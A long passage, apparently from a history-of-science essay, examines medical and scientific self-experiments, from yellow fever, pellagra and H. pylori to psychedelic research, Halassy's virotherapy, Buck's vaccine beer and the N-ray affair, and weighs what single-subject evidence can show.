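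The volunteers signed contracts in Spanish and English, which was unusual at the time. A Spanish volunteer, Antonio Benigno, accepted $100 in gold for taking part and another $100 if he caught yellow fever, payable to a person of his choice if he died. Two Americans, John Kissinger and Moran, refused payment. But Agramonte had hired the Spaniards as labourers to pick up stones, and asked them about the experiment only after they had settled in. The contract stated that Benigno could not possibly avoid yellow fever while he stayed in Cuba, although several susceptible people in the same camp were avoiding it. Jamrozik and Selgelid cite a historian's criticism that the form did not stress the risk of death enough. Everyone the board infected at the camp recovered, but three volunteers died in later vaccine research in Cuba that used a similar form.

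When Reed presented the results in Havana in February 1901, a Cuban doctor, Louis Perna, warned against assuming that a bite must have caused the illness that followed it. Manuel Gutiérrez of Mexico, who had opposed the mosquito theory, had seen most of the patients and now accepted it. He was impressed that Reed could produce or prevent cases at will. An editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* supported the main conclusion but said that Reed went too far in calling the disinfection of bedding unnecessary. The screens had kept mosquitoes away from the soiled sheets, so nobody had tested whether an insect could pick up the germ there and carry it to a person.

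Some doctors were still unconvinced three years later. Oliver (1904), in *Does the Germ of Yellow Fever Have Its Permanent Host*, told a Texas medical society that fomites could also spread the disease. By then the army could point to the mosquito control campaign that began in Havana in February 1901, which had almost eliminated yellow fever from Cuba.

### Goldberger's filth parties

Fifteen years later another government doctor, Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service, tried to show that pellagra was not infectious. The disease causes a rash, diarrhoea and dementia, and it killed thousands in the American South in the early twentieth century. Doctors now know that it comes from a lack of niacin, a B vitamin. Many of Goldberger's colleagues thought it was an infection, partly because it was common in crowded asylums and orphanages. Goldberger noticed that the inmates fell ill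 but the staff, who ate better, did not.

According to the James Lind Library's account of his research, Goldberger first had two Mississippi orphanages serve more milk, eggs, beans and peas, without changing their poor sanitation. Pellagra usually came back each year in at least half of the people who had had it, but after a year on the new diet it had returned in only one of 172 children. In a Georgia asylum, it returned in none of 72 women on a similar diet, but in 15 of 32 women in other wards who had not received it. Goldberger then tried to cause the disease. *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra* (1915), a notice in a medical journal, reports that six of eleven prisoners who volunteered to live mainly on cereals developed the rash and mild stomach and nervous symptoms.

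This was already better evidence than a self-experiment could provide, but it did not persuade everyone. In *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915), a report of a meeting of southern doctors, one speaker suggested that good food would naturally help because pellagra is a wasting disease. A germ could still be responsible if hunger left people unable to resist it.

Goldberger responded by trying to catch pellagra. On 26 April 1916, according to the Office of NIH History, he injected a patient's blood into his assistant, George Wheeler, who then injected some into him. They rubbed secretions from a patient's nose and throat into their own, and swallowed capsules containing scabs from patients' rashes. Others, including his wife Mary, joined what Goldberger called his "filth parties", and some took pills that also contained urine and faeces. Distillations, a history of science magazine,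 counts eight parties and 17 guests, while McCollum, in *Attempts To Transmit Pellagra To Healthy Subjects*, counts Goldberger and fifteen associates. Nobody developed pellagra.

Sixteen people give much stronger evidence than one. If the material infected a quarter of the people who took it, all sixteen volunteers would have escaped only 1% of the time (0.75¹⁶). But at an infection rate of 10%, all of them would have escaped 19% of the time. As McCollum points out, the volunteers were also presumably well fed. That made them a poor group for testing the theory, defended by some of Goldberger's critics, of a weak germ that attacks only the malnourished.

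The self-tests were useful because they tested whether pellagra was contagious, which the diet trials did not address. An ordinary contagious disease should have infected at least some people who swallowed and injected so much material from patients, whatever they ate. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* reports that earlier researchers had also failed to transmit pellagra to animals and human volunteers. A germ that caused pellagra only in malnourished people remained possible, but better food would still have been the remedy. In the asylum, 40% of the participants developed pellagra after returning to the old diet, so the better diet had clearly protected them, whether by preventing an infection or by supplying something the old diet lacked.

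Goldberger still could not say which nutrient mattered, and researchers identified the missing vitamin only in 1937. His trials also could not exclude the popular theory that spoiled corn was poisonous, because he had reduced the corn in the institutions' meals. A few doctors kept opposing the dietary explanation after the filth parties, though probably not just for scientific reasons. Hektoen International (2018) describes southern officials and business leaders who took a diagnosis of widespread hunger as an attack on their way of life.

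### Forssmann's catheter

A self-experiment is more convincing as evidence that something is possible. In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a young doctor at a hospital in Eberswalde, near Berlin, wanted a way to deliver drugs straight to the heart in an emergency. The usual method was to push a needle through the chest wall, which could tear the heart or a blood vessel. Researchers had already passed a tube along a vein into a horse's heart. Forssmann's superiors refused to let him try it on a person.

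Werner Forssmann numbed his arm, opened a vein at the elbow and inserted a thin urinary catheter. According to Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists*, he pushed it in 30 centimetres, walked to the X-ray room, and then pushed it the rest of the way. An X-ray showed its tip in the right side of his heart. He felt no pain and came to no obvious harm.

The X-ray showed that a doctor could reach a living person's heart with a catheter. Forssmann's hopes for the method could not have changed the catheter's position on the film, which any doctor could examine. The experiment needed no control because a catheter would not reach the heart unless someone inserted it.

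His survival was much weaker evidence that the procedure was safe. Even if it killed one patient in twenty, he would have had a 95% chance of surviving. He was also young and healthy, whereas the people who most needed the procedure would have diseased hearts, which are more prone to dangerous rhythms. His superiors were reasonable to worry about this, even though he turned out to be right about the technique.

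Forssmann lost his post, and few doctors adopted the method in the next decade. In New York in the 1940s, André Cournand and Dickinson Richards refined it and used it on many patients. They needed it to measure how much blood the heart pumps per minute. This equals the oxygen the body uses per minute divided by the difference in oxygen between blood leaving the lungs and blood returning to them. For example, if a person uses 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute and each litre of blood gives up 50 millilitres on its way round the body, the heart pumps 5 litres a minute. Blood from an artery gives one of the oxygen readings, but a reliable sample of the returning blood has to come from the heart or the vessel just beyond it. Repeated use in patients also gave doctors an idea of how often the catheter caused trouble, which Forssmann's experiments on himself could not.

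### Marshall's drink

Barry Marshall's 1984 experiment is probably the most famous modern example, and many accounts give it too much credit. Marshall, a physician in Perth, Australia, and his colleague Robin Warren had found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of most patients who had gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) or ulcers (open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine). Most doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid and stress, and they could explain the bacterium as a harmless germ that settled in already damaged stomachs.

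Marshall therefore needed to show whether the bacteria or the gastritis came first. He had tried and failed to infect animals. A colleague first examined his stomach through a flexible tube and took biopsies, small samples of the lining, which were normal and contained no bacteria. Marshall then drank a culture grown from a patient's stomach. Within about a week he felt bloated and began vomiting in the mornings, and people noticed his breath smelled. Biopsies on the tenth day showed gastritis, with the bacteria present.

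The first set of biopsies made this much better evidence than Pettenkofer's cholera drink, because it showed that Marshall's stomach had been healthy beforehand. The second set gave him a physical sign of disease that other doctors could examine under a microscope. His result contradicted the idea that the bacterium could live only in a stomach already inflamed by something else.

But Marshall did not develop an ulcer. His inflammation had largely gone by the fourteenth day, when he started taking an antibiotic, so his recovery could not show that the drug worked. When Marshall and his colleagues published the case in 1985, they proposed only that such an infection might become chronic and make ulcers more likely. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* nevertheless lists the experiment as demonstrating the bacterial cause of ulcers, and *Endocrine News* describes his recovery after antibiotics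 as the first effective cure for ulcers and gastritis.

Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, repeated Marshall's experiment on himself and described it with Gordon Nicholson in 1987. He too started with a healthy stomach and developed gastritis, and his stomach became less acidic for a time. Unlike Marshall's, his infection persisted for years, until a combination of drugs cleared it. Morris showed that the result was not peculiar to Marshall and that the infection could become chronic. He didn't develop an ulcer either. Perhaps one infected person in ten ever does, so even if the bacterium caused most ulcers, two infected volunteers would both avoid one about 81% of the time.

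To find out whether the bacterium caused ulcers, doctors had to remove it from people with ulcers and see whether the ulcers came back. Drugs that reduced acid could heal an ulcer, but it usually returned after treatment stopped. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published a trial of 100 infected patients with ulcers of the duodenum, the part of the intestine next to the stomach. They randomly assigned the patients to different combinations of an acid-reducing drug, a bismuth compound, an antibiotic and a placebo. Among patients whose ulcers healed, ulcers came back over the next year in 84% of those who were still infected and 21% of those who had lost the bacterium.

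That comparison has a weakness because it grouped patients by how they had responded to treatment. The patients who lost the bacterium may already have been healthier, or more careful about taking pills. In 1993 Hentschel and colleagues in Vienna published a trial that avoided this problem. They gave 104 patients with recurrent duodenal ulcers the same acid-reducing drug, and randomly added either two antibiotics or placebos, without telling patients or doctors which. After a year, ulcers had returned in 8% of those who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took placebos.

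In February 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics, alongside acid-reducing drugs, for all ulcer patients infected with *H. pylori*, including those with a first ulcer. It did not recommend antibiotics for infected people who had indigestion but no ulcer, because nobody had yet shown that the drugs would help them. Marshall had been closer to this second group, since he had an infection and an upset stomach but no ulcer.

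### Which claims one subject can settle

A single case can show that something is possible, but only if nothing else is likely to have caused the result. Forssmann's X-ray easily met this condition. Marshall's case nearly met it, because his biopsies had been normal and he was unlikely to have suddenly fallen ill with the same bacterium from another source. Carroll's infection did not meet it, because he had been near yellow fever patients and their remains in the same week.

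One person cannot show how often something happens. For a harm that affects one person in a hundred, researchers need about 300 subjects to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single failed attempt to transmit a disease has the same limitation, which is why Lazear's harmless bite was so misleading and sixteen volunteers at the filth parties were much better evidence than one. But adding people does not help if they all differ from the patients in the way that matters.

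An experiment on one person also cannot show why a disease usually occurs, or whether removing a suspected cause will help. A germ that can inflame a healthy stomach might still cause few ulcers, and mosquitoes that can carry yellow fever might spread it less often than dirty sheets do. To answer those questions, the army board had to expose people to mosquitoes and dirty sheets separately, and the ulcer researchers had to compare patients who received antibiotics with similar patients who did not.

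The self-experiments did help researchers plan those comparisons. Lazear kept careful notes on when each mosquito had fed and on whom. The mosquitoes that bit Carroll and Dean included some that had fed on severe cases at least twelve days earlier, while most of those whose bites caused no illness had fed more recently. When early bites at Camp Lazear caused no infections, the board used older mosquitoes and kept them warm, and the volunteers began to fall ill.

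## Rules for self-experiments, and researchers who take the drugs they study, 1947 to 2026

### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

The US Army's yellow fever experiments in Cuba influenced the first international rules on human research almost half a century later. In 1947 an American military court in Nuremberg gave its judgment on Nazi doctors who had maimed and killed prisoners in experiments. The judgment included ten principles for research on people, known as the Nuremberg Code. The fifth principle forbids an experiment if there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

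Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces the exception to the prosecution's tactics. The prosecutors expected the defendants to argue that the US Army had also knowingly risked volunteers' lives. The prosecution's two main doctors, Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, each proposed a version of the principle that mentioned yellow fever. The defence did raise the Cuban experiments, which an army medical board had run, when it cross-examined Ivy. He testified that he couldn't remember the details but that nobody had carried them out under government or military orders.

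Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out. A researcher's own participation doesn't justify an experiment that is too dangerous for other people. A doctor who lets a mosquito bite him doesn't make the next bite any safer for a volunteer, and Walter Reed, the person most often associated with the experiments, was never a subject.

Later rules relied on ethics committees. In 1972 journalists revealed that US government doctors had spent 40 years observing hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without properly treating them. This led to the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research. *Science Is the Thing* (2025), a critique of the current reach of American ethics committees, traces their power to that report and a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The committees, called institutional review boards, read a research plan before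 the study starts and consider whether the risks are reasonable and whether volunteers will understand them.

It is still unclear whether someone experimenting alone needs a board's approval. Pugh and colleagues report that the physician Allen Weisse wrote to several boards and found that some might refuse every self-experiment, while others may think such studies are outside their responsibility. In the United States, the law or an employer's policy can require review of some self-experiments, according to *Self-experimentation, ethics, and regulation of vaccines* (2020).

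Annas would require review whenever more than one investigator takes part. One of his examples is three Danish doctors who tested whether alcohol can enter the body through the feet. They reasonably saw no risk except embarrassment, but he wanted a committee to confirm this, since a small change, such as putting the alcohol in their eyes, would have been much more dangerous. He would let a lone self-experimenter go ahead without review, but only because he considers this "self indulgence" rather than research. That view is hard to accept for Barry Marshall, whose biopsies gave other doctors evidence about an infection.

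### Weisse's count

In 2012 Weisse published a survey of 465 medical self-experiments from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Endocrine News reports that he found eight deaths, less than 2% of the cases. According to the science writer Futterman, the results supported the experimenter's hypothesis in 89% of the cases. These figures make self-experimentation look safe and very successful.

These figures probably overstate how often self-experiments succeeded, because historians can count only the ones that someone recorded. Suppose doctors carried out 1,000 self-experiments and half supported the hypothesis. If 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures left a written record, a historian would find 400 successes and 50 failures. The success rate would appear to be 89% (400/450) instead of 50%. Nobody knows the true proportions, but a doctor who swallowed a new drug and felt nothing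 had little reason to write an article about it.

The number of deaths also depends on which cases a historian includes. *The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) covers only doctors who deliberately exposed themselves to infections. It lists 43 such experiments between 1767 and 1873 and reports six deaths, or about 14%, from plague, cholera and syphilis experiments in that period. The six include a student who infected himself with syphilis and then killed himself, and a German doctor who died of the disease years later. Another historian might leave both out. Infections were also more dangerous than most of the experiments on Weisse's broader list, which included anaesthetics and studies of normal physiology.

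Even a successful self-experiment can support a bad decision. In 1816 the French doctor Nicolas Chervin drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's black vomit and stayed well, which supported his view that the disease was not contagious. Brabin and Brabin write that his report led to the end of France's quarantine laws in 1828. Chervin was right that vomit does not spread yellow fever, but ships could still bring infected passengers and mosquitoes into port. His experiment would presumably count as a success in a tally like Weisse's.

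### The case for being allowed to go first

Brian Hanley, William Bains and George Church defended self-experimentation in a 2019 review in the journal *Rejuvenation Research*. They argued that research ethics, from Hippocrates to modern rules for clinical trials, exists to protect other people from the investigator. They saw no ethical barrier when the investigator is the only subject, because there is nobody else to protect. They accepted that a single subject limits what a study can show, and suggested ways to improve the design. Hanley had already given himself an experimental gene therapy, and Church later took a homemade COVID-19 vaccine.

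The strongest practical argument for self-experimentation is that it sometimes reveals effects nobody was looking for. In the 1940s, pharmacologists at the Danish company Medicinalco routinely tried its new drugs on themselves and called themselves the "Death Battalion". Hurley, in an essay on self-experimenters, describes how the research director, Erik Jacobsen, felt ill after his lunchtime beer while taking disulfiram. A colleague had a similar experience. They had discovered that disulfiram makes people unable to tolerate alcohol, which a trial that forbade drinking would have missed. Doctors still prescribe it to people who want to stop drinking.

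Medicinalco also shows why critics worry about self-experimentation in teams. The company rewarded blood samples with port, Hurley writes, and each year the most prolific self-experimenter won a plastic skeleton called Jacob. A junior chemist might have found it difficult to be the only person in the department who never took anything, even if the custom sounds good-humoured. Hanley's argument that nobody else needs protection works only for someone acting alone.

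The cause of a single person's symptoms is also often hard to identify. Alex Zhavoronkov, head of the drug company Insilico Medicine, noticed swelling while taking a drug his company was developing. He later thought the drug might have interacted with tomato juice, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Biotech execs in search of human guinea pigs find eager subjects*. He could have tested this by taking the drug and the juice separately and together, several times each, but few people would want to risk the swelling again.

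The Scientist's *Wishful Thinking And The Fallacy Of Single-Subject Experimentation* goes further and argues that every single-subject study is bound to give wrong results. This is too strong, because Forssmann's X-ray did show a catheter in his heart. The criticism is fairer when the result depends on mood or expectation, or when the effect is too small to recognise in one person.

The homemade COVID-19 vaccine that Church took came from the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (Radvac), a group of scientists who began testing a nasal vaccine on themselves in 2020. Scientific American published the objection that it was a tragedy not to test the vaccine in a rigorous study if it might work. More than five years later, the evidence that it protected anyone was still anecdotal, according to Science News' *He made beer that’s also a vaccine. Now controversy is brewing*. Hanley and his co-authors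 may be right that nobody should stop a lone adult from self-experimenting, but other people still need a reason to believe the result.

### Zagury's vaccine

In 1986 the French immunologist Daniel Zagury injected himself with the first dose of an experimental AIDS vaccine, which contained a protein from HIV. He thought it might damage the immune system or even cause AIDS, and felt he could not give it to anyone else before trying it himself, according to the Daily Herald's *Some scientists have been their own guinea pigs in the lab*. Soon afterwards he gave the vaccine to a small group of children in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

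Zagury learned very little from his own injection about the danger he feared. AIDS usually takes years to develop after an HIV infection, so his good health soon after the injection did not rule out the disease. He also could not tell from his own reaction how a child would react. Unlike the children, he had freely chosen a risk that he understood better than almost anyone.

Three adults who already had AIDS later received the product and died. It used vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, to carry the HIV protein. A healthy person can normally control vaccinia, but it can spread dangerously in someone whose immune system is failing. French doctors described such infections among Zagury's patients. A self-test by a healthy scientist was almost certain to miss this problem.

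The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted its researchers' collaborations with Zagury. The authorities eventually dropped an investigation of him, and the vaccine never reached the market.

In the Daily Herald article, Annas said that a researcher's confidence after a self-test should not affect whether other people receive a treatment. Lawrence Altman, the historian of self-experiments, replied that it was hard to see how one person's bias could change the overall data in a trial. He is right about a large blinded trial, in which the researcher contributes one result among thousands. But Zagury had to decide whether to start injecting children long before any such trial, and his confidence mattered a great deal at that stage.

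### Leary in the Concord prison

In the early 1960s the Harvard psychologist Timothy Leary ran an experiment in a prison in Concord, Massachusetts. His team gave 32 prisoners psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, together with group therapy, hoping to keep the men from returning to prison. Members of the team took the drug alongside the prisoners, partly to build trust, and the team also had to interpret the results.

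The researchers reported that 32% of the men had gone back to prison by an average of ten months after release, and compared this with an expected rate of 56%. Leary promoted the experiment as a success for years.

In a 1998 follow-up, Rick Doblin went back to the prison statistics and found that the 56% came from men who had been out for about 30 months. Leary's group had been out for only about ten, with less time to be arrested. After ten months, about 34% of the comparison group had returned to prison. That reduced the difference from 24 percentage points to two, which is less than one man in a group of 32. Doblin also searched the later criminal records of 21 of the prisoners and found no lasting benefit. He concluded that the published claims of a treatment effect were wrong.

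Doblin had founded an organisation that promotes medical research on psychedelics, and presumably wanted the original result to be true. He still found the error, because the prison records did not depend on how he felt about psilocybin. Ralph Metzner, who had worked with Leary, accepted the correction and blamed researchers' tendency to view their own data favourably.

There is no evidence that psilocybin caused the mistake. A sober enthusiast could have chosen the same 56% for comparison, and researchers in other fields have chosen similarly flawed comparisons. Taking the drug may have made the researchers more enthusiastic, but a control group of similar prisoners, released at the same time, would have exposed the problem whatever they believed. The experiment also doesn't rule out that psilocybin therapy can help prisoners. Doblin thought the men had received too little support after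 their release, and suggested a new trial.

### Should psychedelic researchers take psychedelics?

Scientists have taken psychedelics themselves since they began studying them. Humphry Osmond and Abram Hoffer, psychiatrists in Canada in the 1950s, did so partly in the hope of learning what psychosis felt like to their patients. The American chemist Alexander Shulgin later made new psychedelics and tried them on himself, and had what Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters Step Up for Science* calls "bone-melting hallucinations". The practice has become controversial again as doctors test psychedelics for treating depression and trauma.

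People who favour first-hand experience argue that words cannot adequately describe what psychedelics do. They say a researcher who has never taken one may write a questionnaire that leaves out the most important effects, and a therapist who hasn't may mistake a frightening but normal hour for an emergency, or fail to realise how much the music and the room matter. Supporters point out that psychoanalysts undergo analysis before they treat anyone, and that patients may find it easier to trust a guide who has been through the same thing. Doblin's organisation has run a study in which trainee therapists could take MDMA (ecstasy). Some supporters add that people who have never taken psychedelics aren't neutral either, because fear could bias them against the drugs.

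In 2023 Brent Kious, Zach Schwartz and Benjamin Lewis argued the other side in a paper on whether researchers should be "leery of being Leary". They worried that researchers' own use could bias them in favour of the drugs. The concern seems stronger for psychedelics than for most medicines. A cardiologist who tries a blood pressure pill is unlikely to feel that it has revealed something profound about life. Many people do feel this after taking psilocybin, and the feeling is compelling whether or not the drug helps depressed patients.

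Taking the drugs they study may also affect public trust in researchers, though perhaps less than critics fear. In three experiments, Matthias Forstmann and Christina Sagioglou asked 952 people to judge fictional psychedelic researchers. Participants thought a researcher who admitted to using psychedelics had less integrity, but they did not think his research was worse.

The argument for first-hand knowledge is most convincing for planning a session and sitting with a patient, and much weaker for judging whether the patient has improved. A research team could divide these jobs, with people who have taken the drug guiding the sessions and outside raters scoring patients' depression without knowing which patients received it. Patients would still usually know, because the effects of a full dose of psilocybin are hard to miss, and their hopes could affect their answers.

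### Blinding oneself at home

Microdosing makes it easier to hide whether someone has taken the drug. People who microdose take about a tenth of a normal dose of a psychedelic, usually LSD or psilocybin, a few times a week. Many say that it improves their mood and concentration without causing hallucinations. In 2021 Balázs Szigeti and colleagues at Imperial College London published a study in which people who already planned to microdose tested these effects on themselves.

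The participants supplied their own drugs and followed instructions from a website. They put microdoses in some opaque capsules and left others empty as placebos. They sorted the capsules into envelopes, one for each week, and labeled the envelopes with machine-readable codes. Then they shuffled the envelopes and drew the ones they would use for the next four weeks. The draw determined whether a participant took microdoses throughout, only placebos, or microdoses for half of the time. The researchers could tell from the codes which capsules each person was taking, but the participants could not. The sealed lists in the Nuremberg salt test of 1835 served a similar purpose.

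In all, 191 people completed the study. Those who took microdoses for four weeks reported better well-being and life satisfaction than before. But those who took empty capsules also improved, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Without the empty-capsule group, the study would have seemed to confirm what microdosers had been saying for years.

People reported slightly better mood and slightly more energy and creativity on days when they took a microdose than on placebo days. The researchers attributed these small differences to participants who had correctly guessed what was in the capsule, perhaps because they felt a slight physical effect. A real but tiny benefit is hard to rule out, because feeling better could have helped someone guess.

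The study had other weaknesses. The participants bought their drugs illegally, so nobody could be sure how strong the drugs were. Most participants also already believed in microdosing, which probably made the placebo response larger than in the general public. But the study answered the question many microdosers cared about, which was whether people like them felt better because of the drug. It also cost far less than a clinical trial, and showed that self-experimenters can blind themselves if somebody else designs the procedure and keeps the key.

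### Halassy's cancer

Expectation can easily influence mood, but it influences the size of a tumour much less easily. In 2020 Beata Halassy, a virologist in Zagreb, found that her breast cancer had come back for a second time. She had already had a mastectomy, chemotherapy and another operation, and existing treatments had limited success against her type of cancer. She decided to inject the tumour with viruses she had grown in her own laboratory.

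The method, oncolytic virotherapy, uses viruses that tend to infect and destroy cancer cells. Halassy first used a measles strain from a childhood vaccine and then vesicular stomatitis virus, which usually causes nothing worse than flu-like symptoms in people. Her oncologist agreed to monitor her and give ordinary treatment if something went wrong. Over two months the tumour shrank considerably and stopped invading the muscle beneath it and the skin above. Surgeons then removed it. When she and her colleagues published the case in the journal *Vaccines* in 2024, she had been free of cancer for 45 months.

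Her doctors could measure the tumour, so the evidence that it shrank did not depend on how she felt. The shrinkage is reasonable evidence that the viruses had an effect, because tumours like hers rarely shrink by themselves. The 45 months are weaker evidence, since she also had surgery and further drug treatment. One case can't show how often the method works, and Pugh and colleagues report that clinical studies of such viruses have often been disappointing.

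Halassy told *Nature* that more than a dozen journals had rejected the paper, mainly because she had experimented on herself. Some critics feared that other patients would copy her and put off standard treatment, though they did not object to her treating herself. The paper included a warning to readers that self-treatment with viruses should not be their first approach. Pugh and colleagues also answer that any small study of a promising treatment could tempt patients in the same way, whoever the subject was.

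They separate whether people may experiment on themselves from whether a journal should publish the results. A free society usually lets adults take risks that affect only themselves, but publishing an experiment as research can influence other people. They therefore want editors to ask how large the known risk was, whether the experimenter could have reduced it, whether more research beforehand would have helped, and whether the likely benefits were worth it. They conclude that publishing Halassy's report was justifiable, but it still bothers them that she used viruses prepared to laboratory standards rather than the stricter standards for patients, and that her report did not explain why.

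Her institution's review board had decided that the case did not need its approval because it was a self-experiment. Other self-experimenters have struggled with journals that insist on approval. One author appealed after a journal rejected two of his papers, arguing that independent researchers have no ethics board they can ask. According to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, the journal turned down the appeal but agreed to bring his arguments to a COPE forum. Another journal eventually published both papers. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* describes a vitamin deficiency that its author deliberately gave himself. He had a psychiatrist assess him first and explained in the article why he thought it could ethically be published without committee approval.

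A ban on publishing self-experiments would also make the record even less reliable. Halassy's recovery became international news, so people would have heard about it without a journal article. If another virologist had tried the same treatment and the tumour had kept growing, probably nobody outside the hospital would know. Journals could reduce this bias by asking self-experimenters to register their plans in advance and publishing the failures too. In September 2024, Halassy obtained funding to test the approach on tumours in domestic animals.

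### Buck's vaccine beer

Chris Buck, a virologist at the US National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, had a less urgent reason to experiment on himself. He studies BK polyomavirus, a common infection that can destroy a transplanted kidney. Collaborators in Lithuania gave his laboratory a yeast genetically engineered to make the virus's empty outer shell, which cannot cause an infection but can prompt the immune system to make antibodies. Mice made antibodies after eating the live yeast with their food, but not after eating it dead and ground up. Buck, a keen home brewer, wanted to brew a beer with the yeast and drink it.

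According to *Why yeast based vaccines could be a big deal for biosecurity*, written by an employee of Radvac, an NIH ethics committee withdrew Buck's proposal before the full review board could consider it. The committee told him self-experimentation was forbidden. Buck says he could find no such written policy, and that the NIH had previously let him use drops of his own blood in the laboratory. He founded a nonprofit, remade the yeast in a small laboratory in his dining room, and brewed the beer in his kitchen with his own money.

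In May 2025 he drank a pint of the beer a day for five days, then repeated this twice at seven-week intervals, testing his blood before and after. Science News reports that he already had antibodies against one type of the virus, and that his antibodies against two others, types II and IV, rose. The beer contained a protein from type IV, but the antibodies against type II rose faster, and only they reached the level that doctors consider protective for transplant patients. The beer may still have caused the rise, because an immune response to one type can sometimes work against another. He could also have caught the virus naturally that summer, though the timing would have to be a coincidence.

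Buck could have made the result more convincing by first drinking ordinary beer from unmodified yeast for several weeks, to see whether his antibody levels changed anyway. His brother and other relatives also drank the vaccine beer and reported no ill effects, but Buck has no blood test results from them. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, objected that nobody can draw conclusions from tests on two people. He also worried about safety, since transplant patients take immune-suppressing drugs and might react differently from Buck.

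A second NIH committee objected to Buck's plan to post his results on a well-known website for unreviewed biology papers. He and his brother posted the results on another site in December 2025, along with instructions for making the beer. On 2 February 2026 Science News asked the head of the NIH office that oversees research on human subjects to comment on the ethics of the work. Two days later the NIH put Buck on paid leave while it investigated. In its letter, the NIH did not specify what it was investigating and said the leave was not an "adverse action". Buck said he would file a complaint against the official.

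Buck writes on his website that the ethics committee considered the kitchen experiment unauthorised research because it was related to his official work. He gives two reasons why the Common Rule should not apply. The rule defines a human subject as someone an investigator studies, and he argues that a person can no more be his own subject than he can marry himself. He also calls the experiment a kind of personal health care, which the rule was never meant to cover.

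The first argument has some merit, since a lone investigator can hardly deceive himself about what he has consented to. The second is harder to reconcile with what Buck did. He admits he thought the results might be publishable, and he told Science News that the experiment shows a person can be safely immunised by drinking beer, which is a claim about people other than himself. His brother has also sold the yeast to two scientists who support the project, so the consequences may not be limited to Buck.

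Supporters and critics disagree about how the beer will affect trust in vaccines. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist, called this perhaps the worst imaginable time to promote a do-it-yourself vaccine, because many Americans already distrust vaccines. Preston Estep, who founded Radvac, replied that people who make such predictions do not know if they are right, and that a familiar drink might reassure people. Neither has tested his prediction. Buck has been planning an early clinical trial, where a placebo group could drink the same beer without the viral protein.

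## Scientists who judge their own instruments and methods, 1903 to 2020

### N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. He detected the rays by judging whether a faint light had become slightly brighter, so his eyes were his measuring instrument. Unlike the doctors who drank cholera germs or injected cocaine, he was not studying himself.

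Blondlot's discovery seemed plausible at first. Physicists had reported several kinds of radiation in the previous dozen years, including X-rays, and within a year at least 30 papers had confirmed N-rays, according to Hines in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. Some of the claims were strange, such as that almost everything gave off N-rays except green wood and metal soaked in ether or chloroform. Many skilled physicists in other countries tried the experiments and saw nothing.

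In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy and watched the experiments for at least three hours. He described them in a letter to *Nature* that Hines reprints. In the first demonstration, an electric spark behind ground glass was supposed to look dimmer when a hand blocked the rays. Wood could see no difference, and his hosts told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the glass and call out when he moved his hand into the path of the rays. Their calls bore no relation to his hand's movements.

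In the most famous test, an aluminium prism was supposed to bend the rays and spread them into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin line of luminous paint across the spectrum and noted where it brightened. The room had to be dark, so Wood was able to remove the prism unnoticed. The observer still found the bright places in the same positions. According to *September 1904*, a short account from the American Physical Society, Blondlot insisted that he was seeing the same pattern.

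Wood also asked Blondlot and his assistant whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or the right. They were wrong three times out of three and blamed fatigue. If they could see the spectrum, they should hardly ever have been wrong, whereas by guessing they would get all three wrong one time in eight.

Wood's trick worked where 30 confirmations had not because he changed the apparatus without changing what the observer expected, and the observer still reported the expected lines. In the earlier experiments, the observers knew where the prism stood and where the bright lines ought to be, so they would have reported the same lines whether they saw them or only expected them. Believers who repeated the experiment had read the same papers and expected the same lines, so agreement between laboratories was very weak evidence that the lines were real. Wood also relied on the believers'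 own eyes, so nobody could blame the result on a sceptic's poor eyesight.

William Seabrook's 1941 biography of Wood describes the opposite test. The assistant had become suspicious, so Wood walked noisily towards the prism in the dark but did not touch it. The assistant said that the spectrum had gone and that Wood must have disturbed something. This story is weaker evidence than Wood's letter because it comes from his recollections many years later. If it is accurate, the assistant stopped seeing the rays when he thought the prism was missing, although it was still there.

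Wood also doubted the photographs of the spark from Blondlot's laboratory, which seemed to take the human eye out of the experiment. The spark's brightness varied by about 25%. The operator also built up two images, one with N-rays and one without, by shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. An operator who lingered a quarter of a second longer on one side each time would give that image 5% more light. Wood thought this could happen unconsciously, because the operator knew which image was supposed to be brighter.

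He proposed a better experiment with two screens that looked the same, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to block N-rays, and the other dry paper. One person would change the screens and keep a record, while another, who did not know which screen was in place, exposed a dozen or more photographs. The Nuremberg salt test had divided the work in much the same way. If the first person tossed a coin to choose the screen for each of 12 photographs, someone guessing would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of identifying all the screens correctly.

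In 1906 the French journal *Revue scientifique* proposed a similar test with sealed boxes. Blondlot refused, saying the phenomena were too delicate, and suggested that people form their own opinions, which most physicists had already done. Hines cites a historian's finding that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirmation in the years after Wood's letter. Blondlot retired in 1909 but kept looking for N-rays.

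### Geoffrey Chang's mirror-image proteins

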